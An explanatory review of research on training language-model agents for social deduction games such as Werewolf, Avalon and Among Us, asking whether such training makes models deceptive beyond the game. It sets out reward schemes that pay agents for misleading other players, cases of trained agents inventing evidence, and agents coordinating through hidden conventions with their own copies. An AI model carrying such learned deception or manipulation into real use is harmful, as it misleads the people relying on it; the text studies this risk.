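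The GRAIL agent keeps its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that links uncertain facts by rules and probabilities. One rule requires exactly two evil players. A small neural network estimates how likely a player is to be evil from the proposed teams, votes and mission results. It was trained on data from more than 100,000 human games, which included no conversation. During play, the language model reads the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The graph combines this with the other evidence. The agent then follows a fixed rule, approving a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. The language model writes messages based on the graph's probabilities.

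In games between AI agents, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games on average, compared with 71% for teams of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model much larger than the language model GRAIL needs. In a human study, three agents and one person played the good side against two human evil players. The good side won 10 of 15 games when its agents were GRAIL and 4 of 15 when they were o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The difference in the human study narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

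GRAIL plays only on the good side, without Merlin or other special roles, so its training doesn't give it a preference for deceiving. The training doesn't teach the language model to detect lies either, because the trained network only processes game events. With the chat evidence switched off and a small Llama model writing the messages, GRAIL still won 75% of its games against AI agents.

### What remains without the trained part

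Suppose that, when Boris faces Chen's accusation, a language model would choose the false Seer claim from its three candidates 20% of the time, and a trained policy chooses it 70% of the time. Training has made the agent much more likely to tell this lie, but it has changed only the policy. Without the policy, the language model would still choose the lie 20% of the time, and it would answer a customer as if the training had never happened.

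| System | What training changed | Where any learned preference for deceiving sits | Is the language model unchanged when used alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf agent with three candidates | Network that picks an action | In that network | Yes |
| One Night Werewolf agent | Network that picks a tactic | In that network | Yes |
| Stackelberg Speaker | Adapter on the Refiner | In the adapter | The drafting model is. The Refiner is only if the adapter is removed |
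| GRAIL | Network that estimates roles | There is none | Yes |

For the two Werewolf agents, testing the language model's honesty before and after training could not show whether deception had spread, because both tests would be run on the same unchanged model. Finding no difference would therefore not be evidence that training on these games is safe. A useful test would have to include the policy, since that is the part training changes.

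Such a test makes little sense for the policy that Xu and colleagues trained. Its inputs include the player's role, who is still alive and how everyone voted, and a customer's email contains none of these. The policy was trained with GPT-3.5, but it also works with other language models in the same game. It raised GPT-4's win rate against the full agents from 23% to 35%. The preference can thus carry over to a model that took no part in the training, but only while the policy is attached to that model.

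The tactic policy is easier to misuse, because its input is text converted into numbers. A developer could attach it to a sales chatbot, and it would still return one of the six tactics, possibly a deceptive one. Jin and colleagues say that their prompt limits deception to the game, but a developer could change the prompt. The language model would then be following an instruction to mislead, even though its weights had not changed.

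An agent may not need training to prefer avoiding suspicion. In *MultiMind* (2025), another Werewolf agent, researchers programmed the planner to search for the statements that should leave the other players least suspicious of the agent.

The Refiner is different because its adapter helps produce every word it writes, whatever the subject. If someone used it with the adapter to draft a contract or report on a piece of code, habits learned in the game could affect the result, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Training a policy separately also doesn't protect the language model if researchers later use what the policy learned to fine-tune it. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*.

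## Training the language model's own weights

Whether training a language model's own weights makes it less honest outside the game depends partly on what the training rewarded. Each method below rewards successful deception to some extent, though in a different way, and none rewards false statements as such.

### Rewarding crewmates for informing each other

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. Crewmates see nothing else while doing a task. When someone reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, in at most 20 tokens each time, and then vote.

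The players run on RWKV, an open base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers chose it because its compute per token stays constant however long the text gets, and one player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

They started with plain reinforcement learning, which minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\gamma^t r_t-\lambda_{\text{NL}}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid\tau_t)}{\pi_{\text{RWKV}}(a_t\mid\tau_t)}\right]$$

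Here $r_t$ is the game reward at step $t$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with extra rewards for completing tasks. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $\tau_t$ is everything the player has seen and done so far, and $a_t$ is its next action or word. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from the original RWKV, which keeps its messages in English. (The published formula has a plus sign before this term, which would reward drift, but the text describes a constraint.)

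This reward is a very weak signal of whether a message was good. A crewmate can identify the impostor and still lose because the others voted for someone else. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that could already identify impostors, the model soon lost that skill under plain reinforcement learning and voted for everyone with equal probability.

They therefore added a listening loss. Before the discussion and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and reads off the probability it gives to each player. If $q$ is a vote for the true impostor, the loss is

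$$L_{\text{L}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau_t)$$

A crewmate's loss is 1.61 if it assigns a probability of 20% to the real impostor, and 0.22 if it assigns 80%. Training on this loss alone, with random movement and untrained discussion, raised the model's accuracy at identifying the impostor from 20% to 62%.

The other addition is a speaking reward, which uses the same probabilities. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. A crewmate who has just spoken receives

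$$r_t^{s}=B_t-B_{t'}$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. In an invented example, Pink is the impostor, and Red, Blue and Green are the crewmates still alive.

| Probability of voting for Pink | Red | Blue | Green | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| After Red reports seeing Pink leave the room with the body | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
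| After Pink accuses Red of the murder | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Red's message earns 1.80 − 1.20 = 0.60. If Red had instead persuaded Blue and Green that the killer was someone other than Pink, the reward would have been negative. The speaking reward therefore pays crewmates for informing others, not for deceiving them. (The next section covers later training with separate rewards for reading other players and for swaying them.)

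But the reward depends only on what the listeners end up believing. Red would earn the same 0.60 for inventing the sighting, as long as Pink really was the impostor. The trained crewmates did make up evidence, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous outside the game. It is less clear that the crewmates were lying. The researchers suggest that such a small model may just be bad at recalling what it saw. Its messages were also often muddled, as in one sample discussion where Red says he is Orange.

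### Better detectives and trained impostors

In the standard set-up, untrained RWKV crewmates won less than 20% of games, even with a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Plain reinforcement learning did much better, and the full method won about twice as often as that. Most of the second improvement came from the listening loss, and adding the speaking reward made a fairly small difference. Even without that reward, the model tended to state its guesses about the impostor once it had learned to make good ones.

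The impostor in this comparison was a weak opponent because it ran on a fixed model that had been through the listening training but had never learned to play. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors too, alternating with the crewmates, so that each side learned to beat earlier versions of the other. An impostor kept the ordinary game reward but received the speaking reward with its sign reversed. In the example, Pink's accusation lowers the sum by 0.40, so Pink receives a speaking reward of 0.40.

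This directly rewards misleading people, even without lying, since Pink would get the same reward for lowering suspicion with a true remark. The trained impostors accused other players and imitated the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

Even so, the crewmates won 51% to 56% of games once both sides had adapted, depending on the training run. Training the impostors didn't reduce the crewmates' win rate much. The untrained impostors also imitated crewmates to some extent, probably by copying earlier messages. So training clearly rewarded impostors for misleading others, but there is only modest evidence that it made them skilled at deception.

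The crewmates also found ways to win without discussion. When all of them learned together, they sometimes settled on saying nothing and voting out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room, where any murder would have witnesses. These tricks won nearly every game until an impostor learned to expect them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such tricks by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the others couldn't rely on it to learn the same convention.

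### Turning speeches into a list of strategies

Methods that solve games such as poker need a finite list of moves, but a Werewolf player can say anything. To deal with this, Xu and colleagues trained their 2025 Werewolf agent with a method they call latent space policy optimization. It repeatedly sorts speeches into a small number of strategies, works out which ones to use, and trains the language model to prefer them.

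In the first step, Llama 3 8B plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player speaks, the model writes three strategically different speeches, and the program picks one at random. A separate model converts every speech into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that speeches with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then uses these numbers to sort the speeches into a chosen number of groups. Werewolves start with three groups and every other role with two, and each round of training adds one more group per role.

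In their first-round speeches, werewolves most often hid their role or posed as villagers. Less often, they claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor. In a third group of speeches, they accidentally revealed their role.

The second step solves a simplified game in which a player picks a group instead of writing a speech. Night actions and votes stay the same. The solver, a version of counterfactual regret minimization, plays this game against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for each option. The regret for option $a$ grows by the difference between $u(a)$, the payoff the player would have earned by choosing $a$, and $\bar{u}$, the payoff its current strategy earned:

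$$R_{\text{new}}(a)=R_{\text{old}}(a)+\left[u(a)-\bar{u}\right]$$

The player then chooses each option in proportion to its positive regret. Suppose a werewolf's total regrets are 60 for claiming to be the Seer, 20 for posing as a villager and −50 for confessing. It would claim to be the Seer 75% of the time, pose as a villager 25% of the time and never confess. The full game has too many branches to search, so a neural network estimates the regrets.

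The payoff $u$ depends mainly on the result of the game. A win adds 300 points and a loss subtracts 300. Players also gain or lose a few points for events such as surviving a round or losing a teammate. No term in the payoff depends on whether a speech is true.

The third step changes the language model. The program ranks the three speeches that the model wrote at a given moment by the regret of the group each belongs to, then trains the model on this ranking with a preference-training algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization. Xu and colleagues write that they preferred speeches with lower regret. This is probably a slip in the text, because high regret in their own formula marks the options a player should use more, and the agent improved.

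After this training, the model plays another 1,000 games, which can produce kinds of speech that the earlier version never tried. By the end, the accidental confessions had disappeared. There were new groups of speeches in which a werewolf claimed to be the Seer and invented results, or defended the other werewolf while steering suspicion elsewhere. In the last round, the Seer also began asking all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

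| Version of the agent | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as Villagers |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 54% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 23% |
| After three rounds | 73% | 27% |

The opponent in every row was the final version, and each figure comes from 100 games. The reported uncertainty is about ten points, so the upward trend is more convincing than any single step. Under the same conditions, the researchers' earlier agent, which used a separate policy beside a fixed language model, won 69% of games as the Werewolves and 25% as the Villagers, so it is unclear whether changing the weights was worth the effort. In another test, fine-tuning added seven points for the Werewolves and five for the Villagers compared with showing an unmodified model examples of the chosen strategy. These gaps are also within the uncertainty.

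This method rewards deceptive speech only for its effect on the game, and scores it only by category. Nearly everything a werewolf can usefully say is deceptive, so the training mostly teaches the model which kind of deception to use and discourages it from confessing. A clumsy false Seer claim gets the same score as a convincing one made at the same moment. The model therefore learns when to claim to be the Seer, but the preference data can't teach it how to do so convincingly.

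### Imitating experts who explain their lies

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, moved a player's private thinking into a separate module called the Thinker, which uses reinforcement learning to decide what to do. A language model then puts the decision into words.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, object that this design reduces the conversation to structured facts and separates deciding from speaking. They trained one language model to do both, and used an agent built on the earlier design as an opponent. Their game has nine players, three of them werewolves. The honest side includes a Seer, a Guard and a Witch, who has one potion to save a player and one to kill.

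Seventeen experienced players recruited for the study produced 331 games for training and wrote down the reasons for their decisions. Their notes cover deception as well as honest reasoning. In one example, a werewolf has falsely claimed to be the Seer and accused Player 5. He writes that he must now vote for Player 5, because a real Seer would, and the villagers would otherwise stop trusting him.

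Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on this material, along with explanations of Werewolf slang, strategy tips (including how to impersonate the Seer) and about the same amount of general text. The models learn to write down, before each speech, which role to appear to have, how to label the other players, and whom to try to get voted out. When playing a werewolf, they learn to plan a false identity. At this stage they learn by imitating experts' lies and are not rewarded when a lie works.

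### Marking speeches one at a time

The second stage does reward results. The model played with and against other models, including GPT-4o and fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, and Ye and colleagues used three kinds of test to mark individual actions from these games as desirable or unacceptable. The first applies fixed rules to night actions and votes. For example, poisoning a werewolf is desirable and abstaining from a vote is unacceptable. The other two tests cover speeches.

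| Speech | Desirable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| By a werewolf | The village doesn't vote the speaker out | The village votes the speaker out, or more than half of the villagers vote for the speaker |
| By a plain villager | Nobody votes for the speaker | The village votes the speaker out |
| By the Seer | No villager votes for the speaker | More than half of the villagers vote for the speaker |
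| By anyone, as checked by a model such as GPT-4o | It fits the observable facts of the game | It contradicts them |

The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), was designed for single marked examples. Direct Preference Optimization needs two answers to the same prompt, but a speech in a live game happens only once, so there is no second speech whose consequences could be compared. For a speech $y$ in situation $x$, let $r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measure how much more likely the speech has become since this stage began. Training tries to increase

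$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the speech is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is unacceptable}\end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises, and $z_0$ is the average distance the model has moved from its starting version. Training makes desirable speeches more likely and unacceptable ones less likely, but adjusts a speech's probability less strongly once it has already changed a lot. With 12,000 desirable examples and 8,000 unacceptable ones, Ye and colleagues set $\lambda_D$ to 0.7 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, which gave the two groups about the same total weight.

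A werewolf's false Seer claim therefore counts as desirable whenever the village doesn't vote that werewolf out. Unlike the method of Xu and colleagues, this one can favour a convincing lie over a clumsy version of it. But the signal is noisy, because the village votes out at most one player a day. On the first day, at least two of the three werewolves pass the test however badly they spoke. Even a werewolf who said nothing can pass because another player looked more suspicious.

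Ye and colleagues introduced the fact check to reduce hallucinations. It discourages a werewolf from saying, for instance, that a dead player is alive, but a false claim about a hidden role needn't contradict anything the players can observe. Together, the two tests seem to favour lies that no player can check.

### How well the trained model played

The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, won 65% of its games against GPT-4o and 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It won 53% against the agent based on the Thinker design and 58% against an earlier version of itself trained only to imitate experts. Each figure comes from 100 games, split evenly between the two sides, so the last two results could be due to chance. The comparison models are from 2024 and far behind today's best.

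To test whether the model had become better at deception, the researchers had it play the werewolves in 50 games against GPT-4o villagers and counted the villagers' mistakes. GPT-4o's Witch poisoned someone on her own side in 48% of these games, compared with 32% when the model from the imitation stage played the werewolves. The Guard protected a werewolf 34.7% of the time, compared with 33.6%. Both increases are consistent with better deception, but the Guard's is only 1.1 percentage points and the Witch's amounts to only eight games.

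In smaller tests with the 14-billion-parameter model, marking individual actions as desirable or unacceptable led to an average win rate of 54.5%, compared with 45.8% for marking all of a winner's actions as desirable and all of a loser's as unacceptable. Varied opponents also helped. A model that learned only from games against itself won 44% of games against GPT-4o, while one that learned from games with several models won 63%.

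Fourteen people who had each played more than 1,000 games also played against the larger model. In 20 games where one side was entirely human, the model won seven of ten as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers. This is a stronger test than the one with casual players in the previous section, but 12 wins in 20 games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

The human players also had to guess which of the others were AI. They were right about the trained model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Most of this difference came from imitation, since they were right about the earlier version only 53.0% of the time.

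### Trained entrants in MindGames

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the 2025 MindGames competition, in which teams entered 944 agents in four games. One of the games, Secret Mafia, has six players, two of them Mafia. Secret Mafia had a separate division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and two of the top three entries in that division used Qwen3-8B models that their teams had trained.

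Both teams trained their models to copy stronger ones. The winning team, RLGaming, collected more than 10,000 examples from games played by gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The instructions told Mafia players to mislead the others without implicating their partner. In the team's own tests, better instructions raised the win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%. Adding a memory of each player's statements then lowered it to 16.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 45.0%. The third-placed team, Odyssean, trained on reasoning written by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and balanced its examples across Mafia, Doctor and Villager roles. As in the first stage of Ye and colleagues' training, this made the models more likely to produce any lies in the examples, whether or not those lies had fooled anyone.

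The ranking is poor evidence that the training produced good liars, because an agent could place highly by following the rules when its opponents didn't. In the final stage, an opponent made an invalid move in 129 of the winner's 130 games, and 61 of those games ended in a forfeit.

Another team, DeceptionNet, tried reinforcement learning through self-play and gave up. It trained a separate policy alongside a fixed language model, but the policy kept getting worse, partly because the language model revealed its role when it put decisions into words. The listening part of the agent could then learn from these slips instead of from what a competent liar would say. Self-play can only teach a model to detect the kinds of deception that its opponents produce.

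Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as Mafia, which Wang, Thöni and colleagues attribute to honesty training. Even so, one prompted agent won 88% to 96% of its games as Mafia across four versions, while its win rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60%. Along with the results from Secret Hitler, this suggests that a model can often win in a deceptive role without lying much.

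### One model for every role

Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors and crewmates as separate policies, so the impostor's training rewarded it only for misleading others. In the other two methods, one language model plays every role. Its training pairs the instruction "you are a werewolf" with false claims that worked, and "you are the Seer" with true reports that worked. That contrast should make it easier for the model to learn to lie only when its role calls for it.

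Neither Ye and colleagues' method nor latent space policy optimization penalises the honest side for lying. A villager who invents a suspicious detail about a werewolf, gets him voted out and receives no votes herself passes Ye and colleagues' tests, unless the detail contradicts something observable. Latent space policy optimization treats a villager's false statement as just as good as a true one if it belongs to a group of speeches that wins games. The strategy that fits every role is to say whatever other players will believe and act on, which is close to the general habit that would be worrying outside the games.

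A fall in honesty after Werewolf training would be more informative about the systems people use if it occurred in Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5, which were already chatbots, than in RWKV. RWKV was a base model, so it had little honesty training to lose.

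## Rewards for reading other players and for swaying them

Winning is a poor measure of how well a player lied or reasoned, so in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded social reading and social influence separately. Social reading means inferring other players' hidden roles or next decisions from what they say and do. Social influence means changing other players' beliefs or votes through what one says. The team, which is not the one behind the Stackelberg Speaker, trained the weights of five open models from the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters each.

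### Why a win teaches so little

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model play a group of comparable games and compares their rewards. If a game earns the reward $R$, and the group's rewards have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the game's advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes what the model wrote in a game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

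If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the model wins two games out of eight, each win has an advantage of about 1.73 and each loss about −0.58. Every word the model wrote in a game gets that game's advantage, so training makes a good accusation less likely if the game was lost and a blunder more likely if it was won. If the model loses all eight games, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from them. A model that wins 10% of its games would lose all eight in 43% of groups of eight.

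Zhang and colleagues tried this reward with a single trained player among fixed opponents. The learning curves were noisy, and performance often rose and then fell. As in Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us training, the result of each game depended on many speeches, votes and mistakes that were mostly outside the trained player's control. The noise should average out over enough games, because good accusations win more often than bad ones, but running that many games with language models is slow and expensive.

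A reward for winning can still work when combined with other measures. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every player in Werewolf and found that a player's bad turns got credit whenever that player's side won. They started from examples of good play, used GPT-5 to withhold credit from malformed or unnatural turns, and stopped training when it became unstable. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

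### The Assassin who stopped talking

Zhang and colleagues also trained models in one fixed Avalon role at a time, again rewarding only the result. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while the training curves for Merlin, an ordinary good player and an ordinary evil player stayed noisy.

The Assassin's result depends heavily on one decision, the final guess at who Merlin is. A five-player game has three good players, so even a blind guess succeeds a third of the time, and most groups of games would contain both wins and losses to compare. The guess also comes last, so the reward follows directly from it.

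As the Assassin's reward rose, its replies became much shorter. It often agreed briefly during discussions and votes, then made its real decision at the end. Zhang and colleagues think it learned that most of its talk had little value. Its improvement is therefore evidence that it got better at inferring who Merlin was rather than at lying, although bland agreement also helps an evil player stay unnoticed.

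### Rewarding correct guesses

In the social reading tasks, the model must state its beliefs at certain points in the game, and the software compares them with the real roles. If the model names a set of suspects, it receives an F1 score, which combines the share of its suspects who are guilty with the share of guilty players it named. Suppose Emil, in the invented village, suspects Boris and Chen. Half of his suspects are Werewolves, and he has named half of the Werewolves, so he scores 0.5. If he had named only Boris, he would have scored 0.67.

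The reward for reading other players arrives when the model makes its guess about them, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone else votes sensibly. It worked much better than rewarding wins. Qwen2.5-7B's score for inferring roles in Avalon rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. In four separate training runs on Werewolf, the reading reward rose by 15, 17, 20 and 36 percentage points between the first 20 and the last 20 updates. The answers didn't become consistently longer, so the model wasn't getting a higher reward just by writing more.

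The model's beliefs improved most on later days in Werewolf and in later missions in Avalon. This suggests that it had learned to use the votes, deaths and mission results that build up during play, because a model that had only learned which answers are usually right should have improved from the start of the game.

A model can score well at reading other players without recognising a lie, because votes and mission results alone can reveal an evil player, as they did for GRAIL. The reward is the same whichever evidence the model uses.

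### Rewarding a Minion for misdirection

One of the influence tasks, which uses One Night Werewolf, directly trained models to mislead others. The trained model plays the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the Werewolf's side. During the discussion, it chooses a target other than the Werewolf. Its reward depends on how many of the other players vote for that target and whether they avoid voting for the Werewolf.

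The Minion knows that its target isn't the Werewolf, so it earns the reward by getting people to act on a suspicion it knows to be false. It could do this with an invented accusation or with true remarks that distract from the Werewolf. The reward doesn't depend on whether its statements are true. This is sanctioned deception, because the game permits it, but the reward is a much more specific training signal than a win, since a Minion can win by luck without deceiving anyone or lose after deceiving several voters.

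The table shows how much each measure changed between the first 20 and the last 20 training steps.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 points | +36.5 points | +48.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

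The first column alone would be weak evidence of influence, because the Minion picks its own target and could score more hits by learning to pick players whom the others already suspected. Zhang and colleagues let it choose because some targets fixed in advance would have been implausible. But votes also moved away from the Werewolf, which picking a popular target wouldn't cause by itself. For DeepSeek-7B, the change is large enough that the Minion's speeches almost certainly affected the votes.

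The ranking of the models is less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the task four times with Qwen2.5-7B, votes for the target rose by 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points. A single run of another model could be just as unrepresentative. A smaller gain also doesn't show that a model is a poor manipulator, since it may have started at a higher level.

It is also unclear how the successful Minions persuaded other players. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer messages in all four repeated runs, while DeepSeek-7B gained more with a more moderate increase in length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that influence could come from evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a weakness specific to the listening models. If a Minion has found a phrase that tends to sway one model, it may have learned very little about deceiving people.

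### Votes before and after a speech

The other influence task measures the effect of a speech more directly. A player in Avalon sees a proposed mission team and has one chance to speak before the vote. The other players first vote without hearing the speech, then hear it and vote again. The reward depends mainly on whether the final result is the one the speaker was meant to push for, with extra credit for votes that shift toward it.

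Suppose four other players are voting and the speaker wants the team approved. One approves before the speech and three approve after it, so the share voting the speaker's way rises by 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%. If three had approved both times, the final vote would be the same, but the speech would have earned no credit for changing votes.

All five models got better at achieving the intended result, with gains of 21.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.1 for GLM-4-9B, 16.3 for DeepSeek-7B, 12.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 10.6 for Qwen3-4B. Other players' votes also shifted more. Some players might have voted differently the second time whatever the speaker said, but that would have been true throughout training, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

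This is better evidence of influence than the Minion's results, but weaker evidence of deception, because speeches that help other players and speeches that mislead them are rewarded in the same way. For example, a good player might talk others out of approving a team with a traitor on it, while an evil player might talk them into approving it.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model able to use social influence to coordinate a team or help someone correct a mistaken belief could also exploit people's biases or deceive them strategically. They recommend that developers constrain rewards for influence with requirements such as truthfulness, consent and respect for users' autonomy. They also propose checking whether the model understands the situation and whether its influence serves an appropriate goal, as well as whether it succeeds in influencing people.

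### Instructions compared with training

Before training models on whole games, Zhang and colleagues tested how much they could improve play through instructions alone. In the reading condition, the instructions told each model to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles. In the influence condition, they told it to plan what effect its words should have on the others. Each model controlled the honest side in Werewolf, with these win rates:

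| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

The combined instructions raised every model's win rate, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The smallest gain is weak evidence on its own, because it would take about 1,400 games in each condition to distinguish a rise from 19% to 22% from chance. Telling Qwen3-4B only to influence others cut its win rate from 21% to 12%, while adding the reading instructions raised it to 34%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player who persuades others without a sound idea of who is guilty can lead the village to agree on the wrong conclusion.

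They then trained models on complete games, with one model controlling every player on a side. The reward was

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{inf}}+\lambda_3R_{\text{aux}}-\lambda_4P_{\text{format}}-\lambda_5P_{\text{leak}}$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. $R_{\text{read}}$ rewards correct beliefs, $R_{\text{inf}}$ rewards moving the group's decisions in the intended direction, and $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events such as voting out an opponent. The penalties apply to answers in the wrong format and to publicly revealing private information that the rules require players to hide. For a team of werewolves, the penalty for revealing information would discourage a confession that named a partner, and $R_{\text{inf}}$ would reward turning innocent players against each other.

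Training produced far better results than instructions alone. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The starting win rates come from the model before this training, so the rise shows how much training added beyond prompting. These figures can't be compared precisely with the table above, because the games and opponents may have differed.

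The rise in win rate was to be expected, though Zhang and colleagues treat the win rate as an independent test because winning isn't part of the reward. The honest side in Werewolf wins by voting out the werewolves, so a model rewarded for identifying werewolves, turning votes against them and removing them is already rewarded for most of what it must do to win.

Part of the improvement in reading may also come from learning to give usable answers. In the six-player game, the reading score started near 0.05 and ended around 0.70. If two of the other five players are werewolves, naming two at random gives an expected F1 score of 0.4. The starting score was far below that, which suggests the untrained model often gave no usable answer.

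The study also doesn't cleanly show that the new reward succeeded where rewarding wins had failed, because the number of trained players changed too. The early runs that rewarded wins trained one player, while the runs with the new reward trained a whole side. Controlling more players gives the model much more power over the result, whatever the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that winning gave an unstable signal in preliminary runs, but the clearest test would train the same side twice and change only the reward.

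### Against unfamiliar werewolves

A trained agent may have learned only to beat its training partners. In *MINDGAMES*, for example, one team's fine-tuned agents came to rely too heavily on particular troop placements in the strategy game Colonel Blotto. To check for this problem, Zhang and colleagues tested their nine-player Werewolf model against nine other models, playing 100 games against each. The trained model controlled the entire honest side, and the other model controlled the werewolves.

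The honest side won 96% of games against Qwen3-4B, 94% against Qwen3.7-Max and 90% against GLM-4-9B. Its lowest rate was 72%, against Kimi-K2.5. The honest side usually struggles. The prompted models in the table above won between 12% and 37%, and players in *MINDGAMES* generally did better as Mafia than in the other roles. The trained model also voted out between 62% and 91% of the werewolves, so its wins didn't come only from lucky night actions.

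But seven of the nine opponents were Qwen models, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The comparison also has no column for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of each win rate came from training. And the model never played a werewolf in this test, so the results measure how well it catches deceivers, not whether it became better at deceiving.

The trained model could also have won so often by coordinating with copies of itself. Every honest player was a copy, and together they held most of the votes. They may have learned to recognise each other by some habit of speech, or to follow whichever copy spoke first. Sarkar and colleagues saw something similar in Among Us, where crewmates trained together learned to stay silent and vote out anyone who spoke. Such a convention would still work against unfamiliar werewolves, as long as the werewolves didn't know it.

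Zhang and colleagues don't report such a convention, and the model scored between 0.52 and 0.64 at identifying werewolves, which shows that it was doing more than agreeing with itself. If three of the nine players are werewolves, an honest player who names three others at random at the start of a game would score about 0.38. The influence scores are harder to interpret because many of the players the model "influenced" were copies of itself. A better test would put one trained player among untrained teammates or people.

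### Who rated the games

Zhang and colleagues collected 178 ratings of nine-player games, half from before training and half from after. The raters didn't know which version of the model had played the honest side. They saw the whole game, including that side's private beliefs and plans, and gave scores from 1 to 5.

The average score for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and the score for strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38. In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model had the higher overall score in 42, the untrained model in 7, and they tied in 25. The trained model still made repetitive accusations and changed its suspicions abruptly. Its score for playing like a human rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, and in the matched pairs that difference could have been due to chance.

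Even after training, every average was below 3. That is surprisingly poor for a model that had been winning nearly all its training games, and it gives some support to the idea that the model won partly by coordinating with its copies. The raters may also have been too generous to the trained version because they knew who had won. Zhang and colleagues told them not to reward winning itself, but a winning side's decisions easily look wiser in hindsight.

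It is also unclear whether all the raters were human. Zhang and colleagues describe them as invited human participants who gave informed consent, but also repeated the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because of an overlap with the "scalable evaluator". Elsewhere they refer to the "evaluator model family". These terms imply that Qwen3.7-Plus, or a related model, rated at least some of the games.

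Each version of the model received 89 ratings, and the "scalable" evaluation consisted of 74 pairs of games. If a language model rated each of those pairs once, only 15 ratings per version would have come from people. The improvement was about as large without the overlapping games, which makes it less likely that the evaluator was biased for or against a related model. But most of the ratings may still not be human, and until Zhang and colleagues clarify how many came from people, they are weak evidence that people would notice the improvement.

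## Whether lie detection carries over

A model that learns to identify the werewolves in a game of Werewolf might also help people spot a fraudulent invoice or an AI agent that misreports its work. That depends on which of three skills it has learned, all of which researchers call "lie detection."

Suppose Boris, the Werewolf in the invented village, falsely claims to be the Seer. Emil, another player, tries to work out who is lying during the game, and can use votes and deaths as well as speeches. A model that judges transcripts reads the conversation and predicts whether Boris lied. A probe classifies the activations inside the model playing Boris rather than the words, so it works only on models whose internals a researcher can read.

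### Training a detective on Avalon

Most evidence about players, including the gains from rewarding social reading and the Detection Elo ratings, concerns identifying roles rather than detecting lies. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) is an exception because it looks for deceptive messages in Avalon, where players on both sides may lie. It hypothesizes that earlier dialogue could also help detect deception outside such games.

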